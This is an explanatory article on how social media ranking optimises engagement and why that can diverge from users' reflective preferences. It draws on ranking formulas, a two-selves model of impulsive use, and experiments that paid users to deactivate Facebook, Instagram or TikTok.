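# Engagement metrics and what users say they value: the evidence that the two diverge

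## What do online services measure, and what is a reflective preference?

Social networks, video sites and news services hold far more material than anyone could look at, so they must choose what each user sees. Most large platforms choose by predicting whether the user will, for example, click an item, like it, reply to it or keep watching it. They judge changes to their products largely by counts of such actions and by how often people come back. Companies treat these numbers as signs of what users want. Researchers have tested that assumption, for instance by paying people to leave a platform for a set time or by asking them about the posts at the top of their feed, with mixed results.

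In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man opens a social network after dinner to see what his friends have been doing. Near the top of the feed, he sees a stranger's post supporting a cycle lane on his street. He writes an angry reply, reads the responses, writes two more, and closes the app twenty-five minutes later wishing he had never seen the post. When he opens the app the next evening, he finds three posts about the cycle lane.

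### The basic terms

The service's records of that first evening show three replies and twenty-five minutes of viewing. Both are engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and much of what it reports about company practice relies on the participants' own accounts. It is a good guide to how the industry uses its terms.

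Retention is whether and how often a user chooses to come back to a service. Companies measure it by daily or monthly active users, or by sessions. Engagement is measured for each item, while retention is measured for each user, and one can rise while the other falls. If the man argues every night for a month and then deletes the app, his engagement was high but the service failed to retain him. YouTube reported a milder case after it stopped ranking videos by clicks alone in 2012 and added watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term.

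A revealed preference is what we infer a person wants from what they do. If a man replies angrily to a post about cycle lanes, his reply is engagement, and the conclusion that he wants more such posts is a revealed preference. That inference can be wrong. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user might reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out what it is, or watch a video out of temptation. They add that some actions are better evidence than others, and that a deliberate like is stronger evidence than a click. The inference can also be right when the user denies it, since the man may enjoy a fight and be embarrassed to admit it.

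A user's stated preference is what they say when asked. Platforms collect stated preferences through item-level surveys, in which they ask users about a single item, such as whether a post was worth their time. The answers depend a good deal on the question. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different responses, and that it is hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales.

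A reflective preference is what a person would want after thinking it over. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) calls much the same idea "considered preferences" and gives three conditions for them: adequate information, a richer set of options, and enough self-control. Behaviour logs don't record such a preference directly, and surveys measure it imperfectly, because people can answer a question on a phone in two seconds with no more thought than they give to a like. Suppose a survey catches the man just after the quarrel, and his stated preference is never to read about the cycle lane again. On Sunday he learns that the council will vote next month and decides that he would like one well-informed post about it, which is his reflective preference.

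Subjective well-being is self-reported happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and low mood. People want things other than feeling well, so well-being is not the final test of whether a service is good for them. A woman with family in a war zone may follow the news from there every day, feel worse for it, and on reflection choose to keep following it. A user may also regret the hour of videos she watches every night, even if her life satisfaction doesn't change.

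Services could rely more on what people tell them. Netflix, for example, once ranked films by the star rating it expected a user to give. Services rely on behaviour mainly because it gives them far more data. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves records of over half a million interactions. He quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 chose to train their model on completed watches rather than thumbs-up or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more of that data. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) gives another reason, which is that companies have largely dropped systems that use people's ratings because ratings were less effective at predicting behaviour. That test favours behavioural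 data, since past clicks will usually predict future clicks better than a considered opinion will, however valuable that opinion is.

### How a ranked feed works

Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so the service first uses a fast, rough step to cut the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, some candidates come from accounts the user follows, and a model finds others elsewhere on the network by comparing posts with the user's past engagement. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts by authors the user has blocked. X (2026) describes the whole process in the documentation of its ranking code.

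For each remaining post, a second model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions. X's documentation lists fifteen, from liking and replying to muting the author. The model makes its estimates by looking at how similar users behaved towards similar posts. The ranking formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

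Finally the service sorts the posts by score and shows the highest first. This is engagement-based ranking.

Two invented posts show what the weights do. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, which the man has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. Post B is the stranger's post about the cycle lane, which he has a 4% chance of liking and a 5% chance of replying to. A like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10.

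- Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
- Post B: 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54

The argued-over post wins easily, although the man is less than half as likely to like it. If both actions had a weight of 1, the photograph would have won by 0.11 to 0.09. The argued-over post wins only if a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes, so the order depends on a number that someone at the company chose. The ratio of ten to one is realistic. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply in the code that X released in August 2026. Companies often change these weights. In the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018, a share had 30 times the weight of a like. By Narayanan's account, the company cut the weight of a share to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content.

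*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's blog walk-through of the 2026 code, explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, so a reply that somebody else has already written does not add ten points to a post. Post B's higher score also does not mean that it will reach 2.7 times as many people as post A. When Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023, Narayanan warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that a doubled score does not mean a doubled audience, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to them.

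The formula has no term for regret, and it counts an angry reply as much as a grateful one. It can, however, include signs of displeasure. X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting. If the man had a 1% chance of pressing "not interested" on post B, and that action had a weight of −40, the post's score would drop by 0.40 to 0.14 and the photograph would go first. But this works only for users who press the button, and the man in the example closes the app without pressing anything. A 2022 Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

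Real systems adjust the scores after the sum. According to JOPR's reading of X's code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. The second discount would lower the cycle lane post's score from 0.54 to about 0.41, still twice the photograph's score.

Researchers usually use a chronological feed as the baseline for comparison. It shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and involves no prediction. Stated-preference ranking instead orders items by whether users say, or are predicted to say, that they want them.

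### Experiments, and four levels of objective

Companies decide whether to keep a change to a service by running an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to a version with the change or one without it. The company then compares the two groups on a measure such as how many people open the app on a given day. Because the assignment is random, the change probably caused any difference too large to be luck.

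Most such tests are short. Narayanan gives the example of a user who enjoys an app but decides after six months that it has done him no lasting good. The company can see that he left, but it has made many changes in that time and cannot tell which of them mattered. Six months is also too long to wait before making most decisions. For a few important questions, companies keep a holdout group of users who stay on an old version for months or years. Twitter created such a group in 2016, when it introduced its ranked feed, and kept those users on a chronological feed.

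The same metric can therefore serve as a goal in different ways, which Cunningham and colleagues separate into four levels. In the table below, an impression is one showing of an item to a user, and quality is a score that an item gets regardless of who sees it, such as a score for spam or informativeness.

| Level | What the company uses it for | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Setting the aim of a team or of the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, quality |
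| Long holdout | Judging a team's work over 6–12 months, against users who did not get the new features | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Launch test | Deciding whether to release a feature, after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
| Ranking formula | Deciding which post goes above which for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

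The claim that a platform maximises engagement is close to literally true of most large platforms' ranking formulas. Applied to launch tests, it means that teams release the features that raise clicks within a fortnight. It is often wrong about company goals, because companies want revenue and daily users, and engagement is a means to them. An executive who denies that the company maximises engagement and a critic who points to the formula may therefore both be telling the truth.

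The levels can also conflict. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%, which would have counted against the change in an ordinary launch test, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group. At Facebook, a part of the ranking formula based on users' stated views was still judged by its effect on how often they visited. Narayanan reports that the company weakened a model trained on users' survey answers about which posts were "bad for the world" after the first version reduced how often people opened the app.

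### How to read an effect size

Companies usually report results as percentages, such as 0.5% less watch time. That does not work well for happiness or anger, which have no natural unit, so researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of the measure across people or items:

effect size = (average in the changed group − average in the comparison group) ÷ SD

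Suppose people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and the standard deviation (SD) is 2 points. An effect of 0.5 SD is then 1 point, and an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average person in the changed group would be above 69% of the comparison group with the larger effect and 52% with the smaller one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Someone comparing the two groups would probably notice a difference of 0.5 SD but not one of 0.05 SD.

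Detecting small effects also requires large experiments. By the standard calculation, a study needs about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD, and about 6,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. If a study of a few hundred people finds that a new feed has no effect on happiness, there could therefore still be an effect of 0.05 SD.

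Research on feeds reports effects of both sizes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked with a chronological feed. Readers judged the people who wrote the picked tweets to be angrier by 0.47 SD, and felt better about their own political side by 0.08 SD. Changes to ranking have smaller effects on broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation, typically less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The 0.47 SD for anger can't be called "ten times worse" than 0.05 SD for well-being, because the first is measured against the variation among tweets and the second against the variation among people.

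An average also doesn't show who is affected. On the satisfaction scale above, a drop of 0.05 SD could mean that everyone lost a tenth of a point, which hardly matters to anyone, or that one person in twenty lost two points, which matters a great deal to those people.

An A/B test measures only the difference between its two groups. If publishers learn that angry headlines do well under a new ranking and start writing more of them, those headlines reach users in both groups, so the comparison will miss much of the harm.

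## How can someone use a service more while valuing it less?

The man who argued about a cycle lane for twenty-five minutes could have closed the app at any moment. He may have enjoyed the argument more than he admits. Or he may decide whether to read one more reply differently from how he judges whether an evening was well spent. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the second possibility.

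They compare the user to a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it. The host can't tell these cases apart from the empty bowl alone, and an app can't tell from a long session alone whether the user wants more.

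### An impulsive self and a forward-looking self

The model follows one user through a session, which is a run of items such as posts or videos. Two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, share control of the user. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app.

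Four numbers describe the content and the user's situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self and so carries the user on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

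A session has two phases. In the first, the forward-looking self still wants more. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q). The user gains v and gives up W with each item, so the first phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

The second phase starts when the forward-looking self has had enough. If the last item did not appeal to the impulsive self, the user leaves at once. With probability p it did appeal, and the user sees one more item, then another with probability p again. The expected number of extra items is p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p). They bring nothing and cost W each, so the second phase loses pW/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives:

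expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility here means the net benefit of the session as the forward-looking self judges it. If utility is negative, the user does not open the app, and both quantities are zero. The term p/(1 − p), which appears in both lines, makes the session longer and, multiplied by W, lowers its utility, so a person can use a service more while valuing it less.

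### The same session length with different value

The table gives the results when an item is worth 2 (v = 2) and the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere (W = 1).

| Chance of still wanting more (q) | Chance that impulse carries the user on (p) | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | above 5/6 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
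| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a company changes its feed step by step, and each change raises p a little. As p goes from 0 to 0.8, every A/B test shows longer sessions, and the average session grows from 5 items to 9, while the user's utility falls from 5 to 1. At p = 5/6 utility reaches zero, so the user has no reason to prefer the app to anything else. With the next small increase they quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They also prove that when only p varies, sessions are always longest at the point where utility is zero.

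The last row of the table describes a service that people keep using only because they want more of it. Its sessions also average 10 items, but each session is worth 10 to the user instead of nothing. A company cannot tell the two services apart by average session length.

More detailed records of session length would not always help. In the model, swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged but can change the utility. With v = 4 and W = 1, a service with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 has an average session of 6 items and a utility of 14. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the utility is 2.

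### Good intentions, and when engagement is a good guide

This can happen even to a company that has no advertisers and wants only to please its users. The company still has to find out which version of the feed pleases them more, and it can observe session length but not utility. If impulse played no part and items were equally valuable, longer sessions would mean happier users, and the company would be right to aim for them. Its mistake is to treat behaviour as a revealed preference when some of that behaviour is impulsive. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed by the user's past activity would make the same mistake. Commercial motives, which the model leaves out, may well do further damage.

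Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the content that serves the user best, it has either a higher p than that content, or a higher q and a lower v. The second case can occur without any impulse. Suppose a man with perfect self-control wants to fix a tap. With short, clear videos (v = 3, q = 0.5), he watches 2 on average and gets a utility of 4. With a padded series (v = 1.3, q = 0.8), he watches 5 on average and gets a utility of 1.5, because the series takes longer to give him the same advice.

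Engagement is a good guide when all the content on offer has a low p and roughly equal value. If every item has the same value, choosing the most engaging content instead of the best leaves the user worse off by at most αv/(1 − α), where α is the highest p available. With v = 2, that limit is about 0.22 if the highest p is 0.1, and 2 if it is 0.5.

More impulse can be good for the user, since content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too. If v = 2 + p, with q still at 0.8 and W at 1, utility rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, and sessions get longer as well. Up to that point, a company that pursued longer sessions would be helping its users. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at p = 0.905, when the average session lasts 14.5 items.

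To tell which situation it is in, a company can ask users how they feel about a session and check whether the changes that lengthen sessions also improve the answers. A few thousand answers may be enough, although that is far too few for ranking posts. The company can also track how many people visit, along with how long they stay. In the table's example, anyone whose time elsewhere is worth less than 2 per item will visit when p is 0. At p = 0.8, only people whose time is worth less than about 1.11 will. A rise in p therefore produces longer sessions among fewer users.

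A service's design, as well as its content, affects p, the chance that a user continues on impulse. Autoplay raises p by starting the next video before the forward-looking self can decide whether to watch it. A prompt to take a break lowers p, and if many people leave as soon as they see the prompt, impulse was probably keeping them there. A wide choice of videos can also make impulsive use more likely. If each thumbnail has an independent 20% chance of triggering an impulsive click, a row of five has a 67% chance of triggering at least one.

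### What the model assumes

Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit the model to data, so its conclusions depend on its assumptions. One assumption is that users foresee their own lapses. They need not know p or q, but they must correctly judge the average value of a visit, which is why they quit as soon as p passes 5/6. Suppose p is 0.9 but a user believes it is 0.5. They expect to gain 4 from each visit, but they see 14 items and end up 4 worse off. If they never learn, they will keep coming back, and the company could not detect the problem from their return visits or from the number of such users.

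The model also treats items as independent draws from an unchanging pool, so p is the same for the fiftieth item as for the fifth. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this because a session is short compared with the stock of content. But a feed that adapts to what the user has just watched could raise p during the session. The model also leaves out habit, by assuming that what a user watches today has no effect on what they want tomorrow. How interest fades seems to matter less. When Kleinberg and colleagues made each item worth a fixed fraction of the one before, instead of having interest stop suddenly, the modeled users behaved in much the same way.

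The most contestable assumption is that the user's real preferences are those of the forward-looking self. Once that self has had enough, the model assigns zero value to every further item, however much the impulsive self enjoys it. At p = 0.8 the user sees four such items on average, and the loss of 4 is the value of the time they took. If the impulsive self's enjoyment counted and was worth 1 per item, there would be no loss. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the forward-looking view without arguing for it, so a reader who thinks the impulsive self should count can accept the algebra but reject the conclusion.

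### Choosing one film and rating another

The model explains how long people stay, but people also choose what to watch. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) scores every item on enrichment, the value the user gets from it, and temptation, its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but enrichment counts for more in a rating, because people think harder when they rate something than when they pick it.

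Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a gossip video scores the reverse. If a user gives enrichment 25% of the weight and temptation 75% when choosing, the documentary totals 3.5 and the gossip video 6.5, so they watch the gossip video. If they swap those weights when rating, the totals reverse, and they honestly rate the documentary higher.

Recommending the documentary may not help. If the user also has a phone game with a choice score of 5 and an enrichment score of 1, they will play the game instead. They would choose a lively science programme that scores 6 on both measures over the game, and would be much better off for it. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend whatever gives the most enrichment after accounting for what the user is likely to choose. As an example, they describe how one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched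 four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

In simulations, this method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks or by ratings. This is weak evidence because the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, and even the test based on real film ratings used invented click data. Ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by ratings in one case, when the alternatives off the platform were worse than what was on it, because it kept users away from those alternatives. Anwar and colleagues say their model suits video services better than social feeds, where seeing a post is more or less the same as consuming it.

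In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept a list of films they wanted, had three at home at a time, and paid no late fees. They chose films to watch in the future when they made the list, and chose for the present when they picked one to watch that night. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. Volunteers scored 500 of the films on whether each was more something people feel they should watch, such as a documentary, or something they want to watch, such as an action film.

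The same customer kept "should" films at home significantly longer than "want" films. Customers were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the more highbrow one first. The increase was 1.3% on a baseline of 12%, which is small whether the 1.3% is in percentage points or a proportion of the baseline.

The gap shrank as the same customers gained experience, which Milkman and colleagues take as evidence against innocent explanations for keeping a documentary longer, such as waiting for a free evening. If the delay had been sensible all along, experience should not have reduced it. The shrinking gap also gives some support to the idea that users come to foresee their lapses, though it suggests that they have to learn to. Return dates show that people put off the highbrow film, but not whether they were glad when they finally watched it, so the study does not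 show which choice was better.

### Fast choices on Facebook

The Quickflix customers had days to decide, while someone scrolling through a feed has a second or two. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) start from the finding that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should pick up more of the prejudice. In a lab experiment, algorithms did seem to become more biased when they learned from more automatic behaviour. The researchers then compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people respond to fairly automatically. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose with more care.

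Agan and colleagues found that News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, but they detected no bias in friend suggestions. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, users reported behaving more automatically when scrolling through posts than when looking through potential friends. The results were similar in India, where Muslim users' News Feeds ranked posts by their Hindu friends lower.

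The theory predicts this pattern, but the Facebook comparison did not randomly assign users to choose quickly or slowly, so some other difference could explain part of the gap. For example, one algorithm ranks posts from people the user already knows, while the other ranks people the user might want to know. There may also have been a bias in the friend suggestions that the comparison did not detect.

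Quick reactions may feed more than prejudice into a ranking. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues claim that feeds exploit people's tendency to notice moral and emotional content. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) similarly argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn most about what provokes such reactions. Users then see more of that content, and their reactions to it become new training data.

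If this is right, a company could raise p unintentionally by looking for whatever lengthens sessions. But Lerman offers a theory without new measurements, and the theory does not show that attention to moral or emotional content is always a lapse. The woman with family in a war zone, for example, follows that kind of content and, on reflection, wants to.

### Can users steer the algorithm themselves?

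Users who know that a service learns from them might try to teach it better. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to study how much effort that would take. In this version, the forward-looking self decides whether to start each recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to continue.

One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The service offers whatever it expects people to play for longest, and many other listeners want the singer, so it offers her those songs. If she accepts them, she listens for a long time, and the service has no reason to offer anything else. To give it one, she must turn down songs she would have enjoyed.

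Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and 10 every time afterwards. Refusing pays only if she values the next recommendation at more than 80% of the present one. Shirali converts such a discount into a planning horizon, and here she must look more than 5 recommendations ahead. The general condition is:

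planning horizon > value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the singer were worth 9 to her, the horizon would have to be more than 10, so she has to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one. People who do not look that far ahead keep accepting the singer's songs, and the service keeps offering them. Looking that far ahead is necessary only when enough other listeners want the singer. If enough people share her taste for calm music, they can steer the service toward it without doing so.

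A button that takes a little effort to press can make this easier. She can press it to show that she does not want the singer and still listen to some of the songs, so she gives up less. If the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm music does, and the effort of pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

These results assume that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the algorithm has learned how its users behave. They also assume that her forward-looking self makes the decision every time a recommendation appears, which is optimistic for a service with autoplay. This button, like X's "not interested" button, helps only people who press it.

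## What happens when people are paid to leave a platform?

Deactivation experiments can measure what people do and feel without a service, which session lengths and return visits can't, because those come only from people who are using it. Researchers pay randomly chosen users to switch off their accounts for a few weeks, then compare them with users who stayed. In the largest of these experiments, people who left felt slightly better, yet many users ask for a lot of money to leave.

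### How the experiments work

Researchers often begin by asking each recruit for the smallest payment that would persuade them to leave, which economists call willingness to accept. If the researchers paid whatever people asked, everyone would have a reason to ask for more than their true minimum. One solution is to have a computer draw the payment at random. Recruits whose price is below the draw leave and receive the amount drawn, while those whose price is above it keep their accounts and receive nothing.

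A student does best by asking for the smallest payment she would accept to go without TikTok for a month. Suppose that amount is $60. If she asks for $100 and the computer draws $80, she misses a deal that would have left her $20 better off. If she asks for $40 and the computer draws $50, she has to leave for $10 less than she needs.

The researchers then randomly decide who leaves for the full period and check that those people stay away. Both groups answer the same survey at the end. Some people log back in and give up the payment, which shrinks the difference between the groups, so the researchers scale it up to estimate the effect of staying away completely. In the 2020 Facebook experiment described below, the payment cut the usual days of use by about 87%, so a raw difference of about 0.052 standard deviations (SD) implies an effect of 0.060 SD.

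Paying people to leave a platform tests the whole service. Someone who leaves Facebook loses the birthday reminders and the neighbourhood group as well as the ranked feed, so the result can't show how much of the effect comes from ranking. Measuring that requires experiments that change the feed while people keep using the platform.

### Facebook before the 2018 midterms

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) studied Facebook users who deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2018. The researchers showed advertisements to 1.9 million users and randomised 2,897 of them. The well-being result is based on 1,637 people.

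People who left spent less time online and more time on offline activities, including seeing friends and family and watching television alone. Their subjective well-being rose. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. Seeing less political news could explain both changes, since it gives people less to learn from and less to be angry about. Someone who thinks citizens should follow the news would count knowing less about it as a loss, even if people felt better.

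After the experiment, people who had left Facebook used it much less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again, so a person's price depends partly on whether they have recently gone without it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual way of valuing a free service, which adds up the prices that current users demand, may overstate what users get from it.

### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

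Two of the same lead researchers then ran a far larger study with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and reported it in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The main analysis covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Meta supplied the usage records, but the academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text.

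The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only. Before and after, they asked how much of the time in the past four weeks participants had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". They combined the three answers into one index.

The index improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD for people who left Instagram. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result is less certain. Its p-value of 0.016 passes the usual test on its own, but the researchers examined 61 outcomes, and about three would pass by chance if leaving had no effect on any of them. After they adjusted for this, the p-value rose to 0.14, above the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance.

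Both effects are small. Averaged over the three questions and two platforms, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%. Still, leaving either platform offset more than half of the drop in well-being around election day, when the comparison groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse than before or after.

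The effects may be larger for some people than the averages suggest. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for older women and for men were less than half that and could be zero. With Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger users. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the differences between groups were of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.062 for Instagram and 0.046 for Facebook). The results justify a new experiment on young women and Instagram, but they are too weak to support a firm conclusion. Heavy users did not gain significantly more than light users, although they gave up more time.

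People who left a platform shifted much of that time to other apps. About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their app use. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it but did not significantly reduce their total phone use. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and whatever else people used instead, and any benefit can't come from more time offline. The 2018 study found a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on participants' own reports of how they spent their time.

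### What the comparison group's week away does to the estimate

The comparison group in the 2020 experiments also left for a week, so the experiments measure the effect of five extra weeks away. The estimate would be too low if a single week off lifts people's mood for a month or more, because the comparison group would have benefited too, and too high if a week off mostly annoys people and the annoyance lasts.

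Neither bias is likely to be large. The comparison group got their accounts back on September 30 and the final survey began on November 4, so a question about the past four weeks did not cover their week away. After that week, about 90% of the group used the platform on any given day, as before.

The late survey may also have made the two groups look more alike, because people who answered in mid-November were describing a period that included some weeks after the six-week group's accounts had reopened. Controlling for the date of the answer made little difference to the results.

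### Why do people demand money to leave?

The median user in the 2018 study wanted $100 to give up Facebook. That price is a revealed preference because users chose it with real money at stake. If people behave as though Facebook is worth $100 to them, it seems odd that they feel no worse without it, and even a little better.

Habit could explain part of this. Someone who opens an app without thinking may expect the first days away to be irritating, and will want compensation for them. If so, their price should fall once the habit has weakened, and they should use the app less afterwards, both of which happened in 2018.

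People may also expect to be bored or cut off without Facebook, then find that they are neither. That too would lead them to ask for less money to stay off it after a month away, so the 2018 results don't show whether the cause is habit or misjudgment. Either way, the price users first asked overstated how much they would want Facebook on reflection.

But the price people ask to leave may also accurately reflect what the platform is worth to them, because a service can be useful without making anyone happier. The 2020 index consists of three questions about feelings, so it wouldn't measure the benefit of a party invitation or of finding a buyer for a second-hand bicycle. People who left in 2018 knew less about the news, a loss that a mood scale doesn't record. The woman with family in a war zone might ask a high price to leave the network where her relatives post, even if leaving would calm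 her.

The price and the mood effect conflict less than they appear to, because a modest practical benefit could easily outweigh a change of 0.06 SD in mood. They also describe partly different people. The 2020 experiments enrolled only users who would leave for $25 a week, so they did not measure how someone who wanted $500 would have felt.

Willingness to accept has its own faults as a measure of value. People often ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. They may also ask for extra money to cover the nuisance of taking part, such as having to send the researchers screenshots of their phone use. The question also assumes that everyone else stays on the platform.

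### Leaving alone and leaving together

A student who gives up TikTok while her friends keep it may miss their jokes and plans. She might want $55 to quit alone and still wish that TikTok did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in the summer of 2023 with students at American colleges. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

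Researchers asked university students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if they were leaving alone. Those averages fell to $39 and $37 if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave.

Finally, the student chose whether to switch off all participants' accounts, including their own, or leave everything as it was. If they chose to switch the accounts off, the researchers offered them money to keep the accounts on, and raised or lowered the offer to find out how much they would turn down. On average, users would pay $24 to have everyone leave TikTok and $6 to have everyone leave Instagram. If a student who was chosen to decide then logged back in, the break would have ended for everyone, so nobody could switch off the other accounts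 and secretly keep using their own.

The averages for TikTok imply the values in the table below, if we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero. A student who stays on TikTok is at −$24. Users want $55 to leave while others stay, so a student who leaves alone is at −$79.

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| The student has left | −$79 | $0 |

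The student is better off using TikTok whether the other students stay (by $55) or leave (by $39). But everyone is better off with no TikTok ($0) than with everyone on it (−$24). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them than if they had all chosen differently. An agreement to quit together would be hard to keep, because each student would gain by breaking it. The figures are approximate, since they are based on treating a break from TikTok by students at one university as if it removed TikTok altogether.

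People can fall into this trap without any lapse of self-control. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users who get less from a service than from their alternatives stop opening it, so a company that watches its visitor numbers has some warning. The students in the table have no such reason to leave, because other people's use of the platform has made their alternative worse. A company would count them as loyal daily users and see nothing wrong with its retention.

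Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would rather live without a platform why they still used it, and the most common answer was fear of missing out. The researchers can't tell whether these students really would be excluded or only imagine it. They repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, which people can give up without missing much that their friends are doing. Users still put a large positive value on those apps when everyone would lose them, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies is unlikely to explain the negative values for TikTok.

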